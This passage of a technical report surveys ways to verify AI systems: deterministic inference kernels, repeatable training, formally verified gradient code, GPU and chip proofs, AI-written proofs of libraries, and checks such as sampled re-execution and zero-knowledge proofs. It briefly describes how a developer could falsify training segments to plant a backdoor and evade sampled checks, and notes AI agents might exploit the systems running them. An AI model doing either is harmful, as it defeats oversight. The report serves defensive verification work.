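The commenter concluded that developers have to assume rounding errors are effectively random. An adversary who controlled the order of every sum might be able to steer a model into dangerous behaviour. The safety theorem would then be false, and no proof method could establish it. Nobody in the discussion demonstrated such an attack. The variation in the Feynman answers came from ordinary server load, so it is weak evidence about what someone could achieve by searching for a harmful order.

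Omohundro answered that better methods track how errors depend on one another, and that AI provers might find much tighter bounds. But he accepted that bounding a transformer might not be worthwhile, and preferred to have the AI write a simpler program or controller and prove it safe. The commenter thought requiring this for every dangerous application would make AI systems hopelessly uncompetitive.

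The objection is convincing against simple interval bounds. But developers can fix the order of operations in advance, so that an adversary can't choose it and each input has only one possible output. That output still contains rounding errors, so a theorem about the network in exact arithmetic would need a bound on them.

### Making inference deterministic

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released kernels that do the arithmetic for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size, a property called batch invariance. The hardest part was attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens to produce the next one. A GPU often splits this long sum into pieces. An ordinary kernel varies the number of pieces with the current load, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of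 each piece. With a size of 256, it always splits the 1,000 tokens into three full pieces and one of 232.

With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with an improved attention kernel. SGLang and vLLM, two popular inference engines, soon added their own deterministic modes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's mode at about 34%.

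*LLM-42* (2026) argues that batch-invariant kernels are a poor fit for real servers. In its tests, the batch-invariant matrix multiplication was 63% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and a single request that needed determinism cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, recalculates the ones that must be reproducible using a fixed order of operations, and rolls back whenever the results differ. Most of the overhead then comes from the requests that need determinism.

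Another approach keeps the fast kernels but always gives them batches of the same shape, adding dummy requests when necessary. According to *CoRun* (2026), this works because most standard kernels process every position in a batch of a given size the same way. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape. The slowdown in its tests was 5.4–6.9%, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled response times.

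Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the engine switches between them as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few settings that control this choice and fixes them before the server starts. The approaches had these costs:

| Method | Date | Extra time compared with the engine's normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | September 2025 | 112% |
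| Thinking Machines Lab, improved attention | September 2025 | 62% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | September 2025 | about 34% |
| *BlockLock* | November 2026 | 5.4–6.9% |
| Xin and colleagues | November 2026 | 4–17% |

These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so the ranking is only approximate. For instance, Xin and colleagues found that, on their workloads, the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers with growing queues. Detent's speed also depends on tuning. On one model, a workload of long documents took more than four times as long with settings tuned for chats as with settings tuned for that workload.

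### Proving that two runs agree

These systems mostly rely on testing to show that outputs match. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal definition of matching outputs and built an inference engine with a machine-checked proof that the engine meets it. The definition requires that, for a fixed model, hardware and software configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state produce identical bits at every output position that both runs reach.

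The proof has two parts. The first treats each GPU operation as an unknown function of one request's data and shows that scheduling and caching never change the data the function receives. The second uses the solver Z3 to show that each kernel applies the same operations to that data in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Neither part needs a bound on rounding error, because the proof only has to show that both runs make the same rounding errors.

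The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and its part of the proof has about 65,000. The proof still assumes that the GPU, the compiler and the link between the two parts of the proof are correct. It also does not show that the engine's answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

Tests by Qin and colleagues show why a formal definition is useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave matching results in every test. On Gemma 3 4B, one version of the same mode gave matching results in only 193 of 296 tests that varied the batch, and in none of 90 tests that varied how the server divided up a long prompt. Qin and colleagues say that such mismatches show the limits of what these modes cover and are not necessarily bugs. But the mismatches in the tests that varied the batch are failures of batch invariance,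 the property the mode is named after. Their own engine gave matching results in all 5,488 tests on seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a single different bit can affect every later step. Training also uses atomic adds more often, because some standard methods use them to calculate gradients.

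Developers of large models have started to remove sources of nondeterminism. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. In one part of the gradient calculation, each of the GPU's processors writes to its own area of memory, and the program adds up the stored values in a fixed order. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library. It reports "minimal performance overhead" and says that determinism makes it easier to find the cause of sudden jumps in training error.

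ByteDance uses repeatability to find bugs without making everything deterministic. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on a thousand GPUs that set off an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Expert developers searched for five days without finding the cause, which was a race between cores that occasionally corrupted a few rows of one table.

OpGuard looks for such faults by comparing a suspect run with a reference run. Engineers give both runs the same random seeds, data order and kernel settings. The tool then records a short fingerprint of the numbers at each major operation and reports the first place where the two runs differ. It has helped diagnose 20 production bugs and, in a separate mode, detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption.

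Zhou and colleagues found that far more runs can match bit for bit than they had expected, including some that used different training frameworks. But they consider determinism across the full stack "too costly, if not infeasible" for production. Their work is strong evidence that engineers can repeat selected stretches of a large run, but weaker evidence that they could make every run repeatable from start to finish.

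Reproducing a training run exactly on different hardware takes extra work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method in which the trainer logs rounding decisions so an auditor with another type of GPU can reproduce the same weights.

Reinforcement learning gives developers a commercial reason to care about exact repeatability. In this training, one program generates answers and another uses them to calculate updates to the model. If the two programs round differently, they calculate different probabilities for the same tokens. Thinking Machines Lab found that this mismatch could make training collapse, and that either removing it or applying a statistical correction prevented the collapse.

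Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they repeated another team's test of training in bfloat16. With the standard software, the model's reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500. When both programs produced identical bits, the reward rose to 0.84, and training took 18% longer per token. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports better results from exact matching for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

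### A removable cost or a permanent burden?

Thinking Machines Lab calls it "defeatism" to accept small numerical differences as a fact of life. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes exact repetition as a "tractable engineering problem". *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that standard inference engines are already deterministic if the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stay the same. Their outputs still depend on the batch, but an auditor who knows what was in the batch can recreate it, so the server does not need slower kernels.

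The opposing view is that determinism is hard to maintain. LLM-42 warns that batch-invariant kernels would require a second set of kernels solely for determinism, with extensive work for each model and type of hardware. A commenter on a draft of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) objected more broadly that exact repetition depends on every library, compiler, kernel and data pipeline, and that any update can break it. Developers would therefore have to freeze their software or keep retesting it. Some operations have no deterministic version, and vendors keep much of the code secret.

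Cankaya replied that determinism is the norm for inference and cited DeepSeek's work. The commenter agreed about inference but maintained that training is much harder.

Closed-source code may be less of an obstacle than the commenter feared. Yang and colleagues worked out the order of operations in NVIDIA's closed matrix library by studying its outputs, then wrote kernels that matched it bit for bit on three types of GPU, except in cases affected by a bug they found in the library. They also built a tool that can prove two compiled kernels will always give identical results. But they warn that a driver update can change a program's results even if the program itself hasn't changed.

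The measured overhead of 4–17% is modest, which supports the optimists, at least for inference. Developers who want stable reinforcement learning may accept it even if nobody asks them to verify anything. Upkeep is a more serious concern. The Gemma tests show that a mode that works for one model can fail on another. LMSYS (2026), which develops SGLang, describes writing new fixed-order sums for a new model's design. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) notes that one earlier way of matching training and inference still needed two aligned copies of the model. Detent needs a new selection program for each family of kernels, although Xin and colleagues plan to have language models help write these programs.

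How much determinism developers need depends on what they want to prove. A proof that gradient code is correct can allow a range of rounded results, so it does not require determinism. Comparing runs bit for bit does require it, but only for the part of the computation that someone wants to repeat.

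## Verified code for training and inference, and what proof now costs

In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill wrote gradient code with a machine-checked proof and used it to train a network. Their system, Certigrad, is written in the proof assistant Lean and described in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. Certigrad trains networks that make random choices as they run, so it has to minimize the average loss (the training error) over those choices. Calculating the exact gradient of that average is usually impractical, so Certigrad draws one set of random choices and calculates a gradient from it. They proved that these sampled gradients are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the true gradient.

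Suppose the loss is (w + e)², where w is a weight and e is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The average loss is w² + 1, so the true gradient is 2w, or 6 when w is 3. A correct program returns 2(w + e), which is 8 half the time and 4 the other half. These average 6, so the program's gradients are unbiased. A program missing the factor of 2 would return 4 or 2, averaging 3. The network would still learn, only more slowly, so the bug could go unnoticed for a long time, but an attempt to prove the gradients unbiased would fail at once.

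Selsam, Liang and Dill used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate its inputs. It performed about as well as the same model in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. But their proof assumed exact real numbers, while the program used floating-point arithmetic. They also took some standard mathematical facts as axioms and relied on Eigen, an unverified library, for matrix arithmetic. The proof therefore covered the logic of the gradient program but not the numerical code beneath it.

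*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* extends this kind of proof to the layers of modern networks, including convolution, layer normalization and self-attention. For each one, Lean checks that the gradient code returns the exact derivative. Lean also generates the GPU program from the verified definitions, printing it in StableHLO, a language that machine-learning compilers accept. The book treats this step as providing a different kind of certainty from proof. A bug in the printing code could still make the GPU program differ from the definitions.

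### TorchLean: one meaning for a model

A correct proof may not apply to the model the developer wrote. Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, export it to a standard format such as ONNX, and give the exported file to a verifier. A common export method is to run the model on a sample input and record the operations. Suppose a program returns x if x is at most 1, and 10x otherwise. A recording made with x = 0.5 contains only the first rule. A verifier could then prove that the output never exceeds 5 for inputs between 0 and 5, although the real program returns 50 when x is 5.

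In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by giving a model a single mathematical meaning. A developer defines the network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch's. TorchLean translates the program into a computation graph, which is a sequence of basic operations (such as matrix multiplication and ReLU) that pass results to one another. Each operation has one formal definition, and the graph's meaning is the function computed by carrying out the operations in order. TorchLean runs, differentiates and verifies this same graph, and can treat its numbers as exact reals for theorems, float32 values for execution, or intervals for bounds.

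The translation has to preserve the program's meaning. George and colleagues say it is intended to do so for a supported set of operations, so it may not for code that uses unusual features.

TorchLean also catches a common mistake, mismatched array shapes, before the program runs. Suppose a PyTorch program stores three predictions as a column and three labels as a plain list. If it subtracts one from the other, PyTorch expands both into three-by-three tables without warning and returns nine differences instead of three. Training then pulls every prediction towards all three labels. In TorchLean, an array's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects the subtraction unless the developer explicitly requests the expansion.

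In the gradient theorem, George and colleagues prove that backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients, gives the true derivative for any graph whose basic operations have correct derivative rules. A new operation then needs only a proof of its own rule. For example, the graph for x² + 3x uses x twice, so at x = 2 backpropagation has to add 2x = 4 from the square and 3 from the other term to get 7. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 3. ReLU, which has no derivative at 0, needs a version of the theorem with extra conditions.

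To handle rounding, TorchLean defines float32 arithmetic bit by bit. Its developers proved that, for basic operations, this definition agrees with a simpler model that computes each exact result and then rounds it, as long as nothing overflows or becomes invalid. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are much faster, but the Lean kernel cannot check proofs about their arithmetic.

TorchLean's precise, bit-level arithmetic is extremely slow. In one experiment, a program searched for inputs on which a neural controller might violate its safety conditions. The search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

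### Checking another program's answer

TorchLean can find bounds itself or check a certificate for a bound found by an outside solver. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½), a solver might try many slopes before choosing ½. A checker only has to confirm that this slope gives a valid lower bound on the second ReLU, then redo the subtraction to get f ≤ 0.75. VNN-COMP does not yet require this sort of evidence from tools that claim a proof.

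George and colleagues tried the approach on 30 verification problems for networks that read handwritten digits. TorchLean's own methods proved at most six. An outside solver on a GPU found bounds good enough for 13, but Lean must check the certificates before these count as TorchLean results. Even TorchLean's own proofs rely on Lean's fast floating-point numbers, so the arithmetic remains part of the trusted base.

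Another test used a linear classifier with 64 inputs and ten outputs, far smaller than the smallest networks in VNN-COMP. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and TorchLean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each input. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds, but a linear classifier has no ReLUs, which cause the exponential growth in cases that makes larger networks hard to check.

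TorchLean can call fast GPU kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, but it has no proof that they match its formal definitions. For each kernel, it specifies what agreement would mean, including the expected shapes, memory layout, rounding and order of additions. If that agreement has only been tested, TorchLean records it as an assumption. For example, it includes a theorem that FlashAttention, a faster way to organize attention, computes the same function as the ordinary method, but the theorem does not cover the CUDA code that implements FlashAttention.

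### Numbat: agreement with a reference

In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) describe a complete machine-learning stack, also called Numbat, written in the programming language Zig. They use "verifying" to mean comparing the stack with a widely used existing implementation, rather than proving it correct. The comparison covers individual operations, network modules, single training steps, the course of a whole run, and the final accuracy. During training, an automatic monitor compares the run with a reference run on the same machine and can stop it if the two diverge.

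Tran and Dang chose this approach because nobody has written down everything a modern training recipe does. Published descriptions often leave out details such as which calculations use 16-bit numbers or how the optimizer groups the weights. A mismatch in either can lower the final accuracy without causing an error. Their comparisons exposed ten such mismatches. The tests also found a bug in Numbat's JPEG decoder that changed pixel values by 9 to 20 brightness levels on average. A theorem about gradients could not have revealed that bug, because the gradients would still have been correct for the wrongly decoded images.

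As a final test, they trained an object detector with 25.9 million parameters for 500 passes through its training data. It scored 0.4956 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with the reference's published score of 0.502. The small remaining gap could be due to chance or another undiscovered difference. Comparison with a reference also cannot reveal mistakes in the reference. Still, the method covered the whole pipeline from image files to final accuracy, which no existing proof does.

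### GPU code, compilers and chips

Kernels are hard to test because thousands of threads, each a small stream of instructions, run at the same time. Suppose a kernel processes 1,000 numbers, one per thread, with threads in groups of 256. It needs four groups, which make 1,024 threads, so the last 24 should do nothing. If the programmer forgets to add a bounds check, those 24 threads read and write past the end of the array, but a test with 1,024 numbers would miss this bug.

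Timing causes other bugs. If a shared total is 10 and two threads add 5 and 7 to it, both may read the 10 before either writes its result. The total is then 15 or 17 instead of 22. This is a data race, and a program with one can pass thousands of tests if the threads' updates happen not to overlap. A proof that a kernel has no data races covers every possible timing.

The problem has become more pressing as language models write more kernels. KernelBench, a popular benchmark for this task, uses a fixed set of tests that accepts some buggy kernels and rejects some correct ones. On the benchmark's first level, researchers automatically proved that 74% of a language model's kernels were memory-safe and free of data races, taking about three minutes per kernel. Proving that a kernel computes the right function was harder, and their method succeeded only for some of the kernels that process each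 number separately.

The kernel then has to go through a compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, the verified C compiler, among the first major successes of large-scale software verification, but CompCert does not compile GPU code. NVIDIA's compiler first turns a CUDA program into PTX, a documented instruction language, and then into machine code for a particular GPU. In 2019, Daniel Lustig and two colleagues at NVIDIA published a formal model of when one PTX thread can see what another has written to memory. Such a model lets people state theorems about PTX programs. But closed software does the final translation to machine code, so anyone who proves a PTX program correct still has to trust that step.

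Chip designers have used formal verification longer than most programmers have. After Intel's Pentium processor was found in 1994 to give wrong answers to some divisions, manufacturers invested heavily in proofs about arithmetic. They can't test every input because a division unit for 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. In 2023, engineers split the problem into smaller parts and proved a double-precision division unit correct in 7.5 hours of computing.

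Designers usually prove parts of a chip correct and test the whole design by simulating it on random inputs. A proof about a design assumes the factory makes the chip correctly and the chip does not wear out, so the proof cannot prevent silent data corruption from faulty hardware.

AI companies have started to work on this layer too. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, cites Harmonic, a company that says its AI system verifies C programs and hardware designs. The evidence Keles links to is Harmonic's own product documentation.

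*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a formal-methods specialist, working alone with AI agents on consumer subscriptions, took five weeks to build a stack that ran from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified stacks took expert teams years. However, the new stack's layers have different grades of verification, and the specialist does not claim that other researchers would get the same result.

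### What proof used to cost

The usual baseline for proof effort is the operating-system kernel seL4. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that it had about 8,700 lines of C, and that proving this code met its specification took 11 person-years, or about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years if we include the tools and proof libraries the team developed.

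At 1.3 person-years per thousand lines, verifying a million-line library would take 1,300 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because the seL4 team designed its kernel to be small and easy to verify. The effort required helps explain why most companies never considered verification.

Language models first helped with individual proof steps. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex steps on its own but still needed an expert to manage the project. It therefore made experts faster but was of little use to a company without one.

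By September 2026, the work needed much less supervision. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the company's software kit for building agents. After a couple of short prompts, the model produced 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which benefits if customers believe verification still needs experts, but their main criticism is sound. The model had written its own formal description of the code, so a proof could hold for that description without holding for the program.

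### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic worked directly on real compiled programs in a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Its authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier worked on compact proofs about small transformers.

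*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. For each library, developers had already written small test programs that feed these inputs to its functions.

The project turned these tests into specifications. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports that Claude had to prove no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far too many for a fuzzer to try. This specification is partial, like Rust's guarantee of memory safety, so nobody had to define what each library is for.

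Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq about compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so a compiler bug could not invalidate them. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Keles gives a total of a billion lines, but the headline of Smith's report also gives 180 million.

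The effort exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, which means the program could write more data into an area of memory than the area could hold. Suppose a program reads a length from a file and copies that many bytes into a 256-byte space. To prove this safe, Claude would have to show that the length is never more than 256. If nothing in the program checks the length, Claude can't complete the proof, because a file could give a length of 300. A fuzzer finds the same bug only if it happens to generate such a file.

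Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. This is a stronger result than proving that the code never crashes, because a program that never crashes can still decompress a file incorrectly. In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, using the verification tool Verus.

People could not practically have written this much proof. The seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines and took 11 person-years, or about 18,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take almost 10,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the labor saved, because machine-written proofs can be much longer than necessary and most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program does not fail, whereas the seL4 team proved that its kernel does everything its specification requires.

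The guarantees are also limited to the functions that the test programs call, so a bug elsewhere in the library could survive. An application might use the library in a way that the test programs do not, for instance by calling it from two threads at once. Most servers have x86 or Arm processors, and a compiler could introduce a bug in the machine code for those processors that is absent from the RISC-V version.

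These libraries aren't specific to machine learning, but pipelines depend on many like them. PNG images, for example, use zlib's compressed format. The project is the best evidence so far that AI can verify large amounts of existing code against simple specifications. It provides less evidence about code whose correct behaviour is harder to define, such as a training recipe.

### What cheaper proof leaves undone

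*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why formal verification is still uncommon. Some software lacks suitable tools, using the tools is expensive, and people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI has clearly reduced the expense and can help build tools. Adoption may be slower to change, because a company has little reason to replace a fast, familiar library with a verified one that lacks features it needs.

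Tolmach and Klaus, like Dodds, see specification as the main bottleneck once proofs are easy to produce. The Anthropic and Theorem project is a partial counterexample, since its specifications came from existing tests. Those tests were useful because everyone agrees that a library shouldn't corrupt memory. For a property such as "this data pipeline does not introduce bias", engineers have no such test to turn into a specification.

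Galois' *High Voltage* announces an initiative with the AI company Math, Inc., funded by the research organization RAND, to verify the old C code behind critical infrastructure. The initiative aims to cut the time required from person-years to person-days, a reduction of roughly 200-fold. Galois acknowledges that it still has to show the approach works at scale.

Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, is closer to the machine-learning pipeline. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL have begun building software to serve language models with machine-checked guarantees. The team wants to rule out faults that would let an attacker shut down the service or let one customer's data leak to another on the same GPU. Properties like these are much easier to specify than the quality of a model's answers.

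Such work has support among security researchers, though it is not their first priority. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues for verification partly because AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems that run them. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs practical for many parts of those systems.

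### Which layers have proofs

The proofs available today cover parts of almost every layer, but seldom the software that developers use to train and run large models.

| Layer | What researchers have proved | What large-scale developers mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Memory safety of some file-handling libraries | Tests and manual inspection |
| Gradient code | Correct derivatives in Certigrad and TorchLean, for supported operations | Tests of PyTorch and similar libraries |
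| Training recipe | Little beyond the gradients | Trial runs and comparison with earlier results |
| Compilers | Correct translation of C by CompCert | Tests of machine-learning and GPU compilers |
| GPU kernels | Memory safety and absence of data races for many simple kernels | Tests and comparison with slower code |
| Chips | Correctness of arithmetic units and other parts | Proofs for parts, simulation of the whole |
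| Trained weights | Robustness and similar properties of small networks | Benchmarks and adversarial testing |
| Inference engine | Repeatable output from the engine by Qin and colleagues | Tests and monitoring |

Connecting these results is a separate problem. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a GPU calculates the gradient of a particular model correctly. TorchLean can provide a theorem about the model's graph in exact arithmetic. The engineer then needs a bound on the rounding error, and proofs that each kernel implements its operation within that bound, that the compiler preserves the kernel's behaviour, and that the GPU executes the machine code as its instruction set defines. The full proof is incomplete if any of these is missing, and outsiders cannot inspect the step from PTX to machine code.

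Data and weights also have to pass between programs. A training program might scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, while the inference software leaves them between 0 and 255. Each program could meet its own specification and the model would still give bad answers. To prevent this, the engineer needs a theorem that covers both programs and states which scale they share.

The existing proofs also use different formal languages: Rocq for CompCert, Isabelle (another proof assistant) for seL4 and Lean for TorchLean. Each project has its own definition of what a program or a number is. Before an engineer can combine their theorems to show that the whole system is correct, someone has to prove that the definitions match wherever two layers meet, or rewrite the proofs in a common language. AI may make that translation much less work, but people will still have to check that the final theorem describes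 the system they run.

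## Evidence that a run was carried out as declared

Evidence of execution integrity shows that the declared run is the one that took place. Even a complete set of proofs about the training software would not show this, because a company could publish verified code and train its model with different code.

Regulators might want such evidence as much as customers do. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations, but regulators have to take the developer's word for how many were used, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problem with each other.

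A run can go exactly as declared and still produce a harmful or useless model. Suppose the declared dataset for a medical classifier has the labels "benign" and "malignant" swapped. Training on that dataset produces a model that classifies malignant tumours as benign, even though the evidence correctly shows that the run was carried out as declared.

### Recomputing a random sample

The simplest check is to repeat the whole run, but that costs as much as the run did. Sampled re-execution repeats only a small part of it:

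1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint (the weights and the optimizer's state) and a list of the data used since the last one.
2. The developer commits to these records by publishing a fingerprint of them.
3. The checker then picks some segments of the run at random.
4. The developer hands over the records for those segments, and the checker confirms that they match the fingerprint.
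5. The checker reruns each segment from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the declared one.

The fingerprint is usually the root of a Merkle tree. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. The developer hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs to the tree, the developer supplies one neighbouring hash per level, which is 20 hashes for a tree of a million records. The checker must choose which segments to check after the developer publishes the root. Otherwise, the developer could run those segments honestly and invent the rest.

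Even if the developer was honest, a rerun may not match exactly because GPUs can add numbers in different orders, so the checker allows a tolerance. One measure of the error is the distance between the recomputed and declared final weights, divided by the distance the weights moved in the rerun. If the weights moved 2 units and the declared weights are 0.001 units off, the error is 0.0005. A developer who skipped the segment and submitted the starting weights again would have an error of 1.

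If a fraction q of the steps is false and the checker picks k steps at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − (1−q)^k, because (1−q)^k is the chance that all k are genuine. With q = 1% and k = 300, the chance is about 95%. This holds whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million, so larger runs need a smaller share of their steps checked.

Checking a random sample of steps is much less likely to catch rare tampering than widespread tampering. If only 0.1% of the steps are false, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 checks. If a single step in a million is false, it takes 950,000. A developer might need to falsify only one segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. These figures also assume that every false step fails when checked, but researchers have shown that dishonest developers could forge the records used in early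 versions of this method, known as proof-of-learning.

### SciCheck

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested sampled re-execution on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They simulated developers who flipped the signs of some gradients, corrupted some of the training data, or trained for only part of the run and invented the rest. The checker reran ten segments of 50 steps each.

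This caught every run with altered gradients or data, because those attacks affect every segment. Partly invented runs passed about as often as the formula predicts:

| Share of the run invented | Predicted maximum share that pass | Measured share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% was for an image classifier, where 22 of 45 dishonest runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten picks landed on an invented segment. In the other, the checker picked the segment in which the developer had stopped training. The first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so the error was only 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was this loose because some of the classifier's GPU routines don't give exactly the same result every time.

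SciCheck also compares statistics about the developer's gradients with those from a training run by the checker. These statistics were almost useless against invented runs, since a developer can copy them from genuine training. Detection depended mostly on re-execution. Together, the two checks had F1 scores (which combine missed cheats and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) between 0.906 and 0.976, and they rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs for any network type.

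Verification took 1.5–2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Most of that time was spent on the checker's own training run, while rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A checker who skipped that training run would need another way to set the tolerance.

The prototype does not check that each segment starts where the previous one ended. A developer could therefore submit records from an honest run together with a different model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest comparing the hashes of neighbouring segments, which would add very little overhead. They did not test records designed specifically to pass re-execution.

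### Proving a computation without revealing it

Re-execution requires the checker to have the weights and data, which companies usually keep secret. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or data.

The developer commits to the weights, then writes the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. A program called the prover commits to all the intermediate values and shows that they satisfy the equations. For functions such as exponentials, it shows that each input-output pair it used is in a table of correct pairs. Random masks hide anything the proof would otherwise reveal.

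Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of sums of products, which a method called sumcheck can verify quickly. For example, a prover might claim that g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

- The prover adds the two cases for y and sends the result, 5x + 3. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
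- The checker picks a random x, say 7, which makes 5x + 3 equal to 38. The prover sends g(7, y) = 14 + 10y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 14 and 24, which add up to 38 as they should.
- The checker picks a random y, say 4, which makes 14 + 10y equal to 54, and confirms that g(7, 4) is also 54.

A prover who claimed that the total was 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so with billions of possible values of x, the false formula would almost certainly disagree with the true one at the value the checker picked. The prover would then have to keep sending false formulas until the last check exposed it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

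A proof that a run was carried out as declared is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are designed for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

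### The largest models proved so far

The largest model with a zero-knowledge proof of inference is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that produced the proof. According to *Sable*, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. That rate works out to about nine seconds per 1,024-token window when the GPU proves 24 windows together.

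By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the window. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Sable proves whole replies from a 32-billion-parameter model, including how the model picked each word. Sable does not hide the weights completely, so a company that used it for a secret model would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

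The record for proving training is one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model, set by a system called VeriLoRA. VeriLoRA handles LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it is long, often random, and carries its state from step to step.

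*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a finished checkpoint performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, instead of proving every training step. This shows what the model can do but not how the developer trained it.

| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token window | about 9 s |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
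| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | up to 249 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A checkpoint's result on 512 tokens | 131 s |

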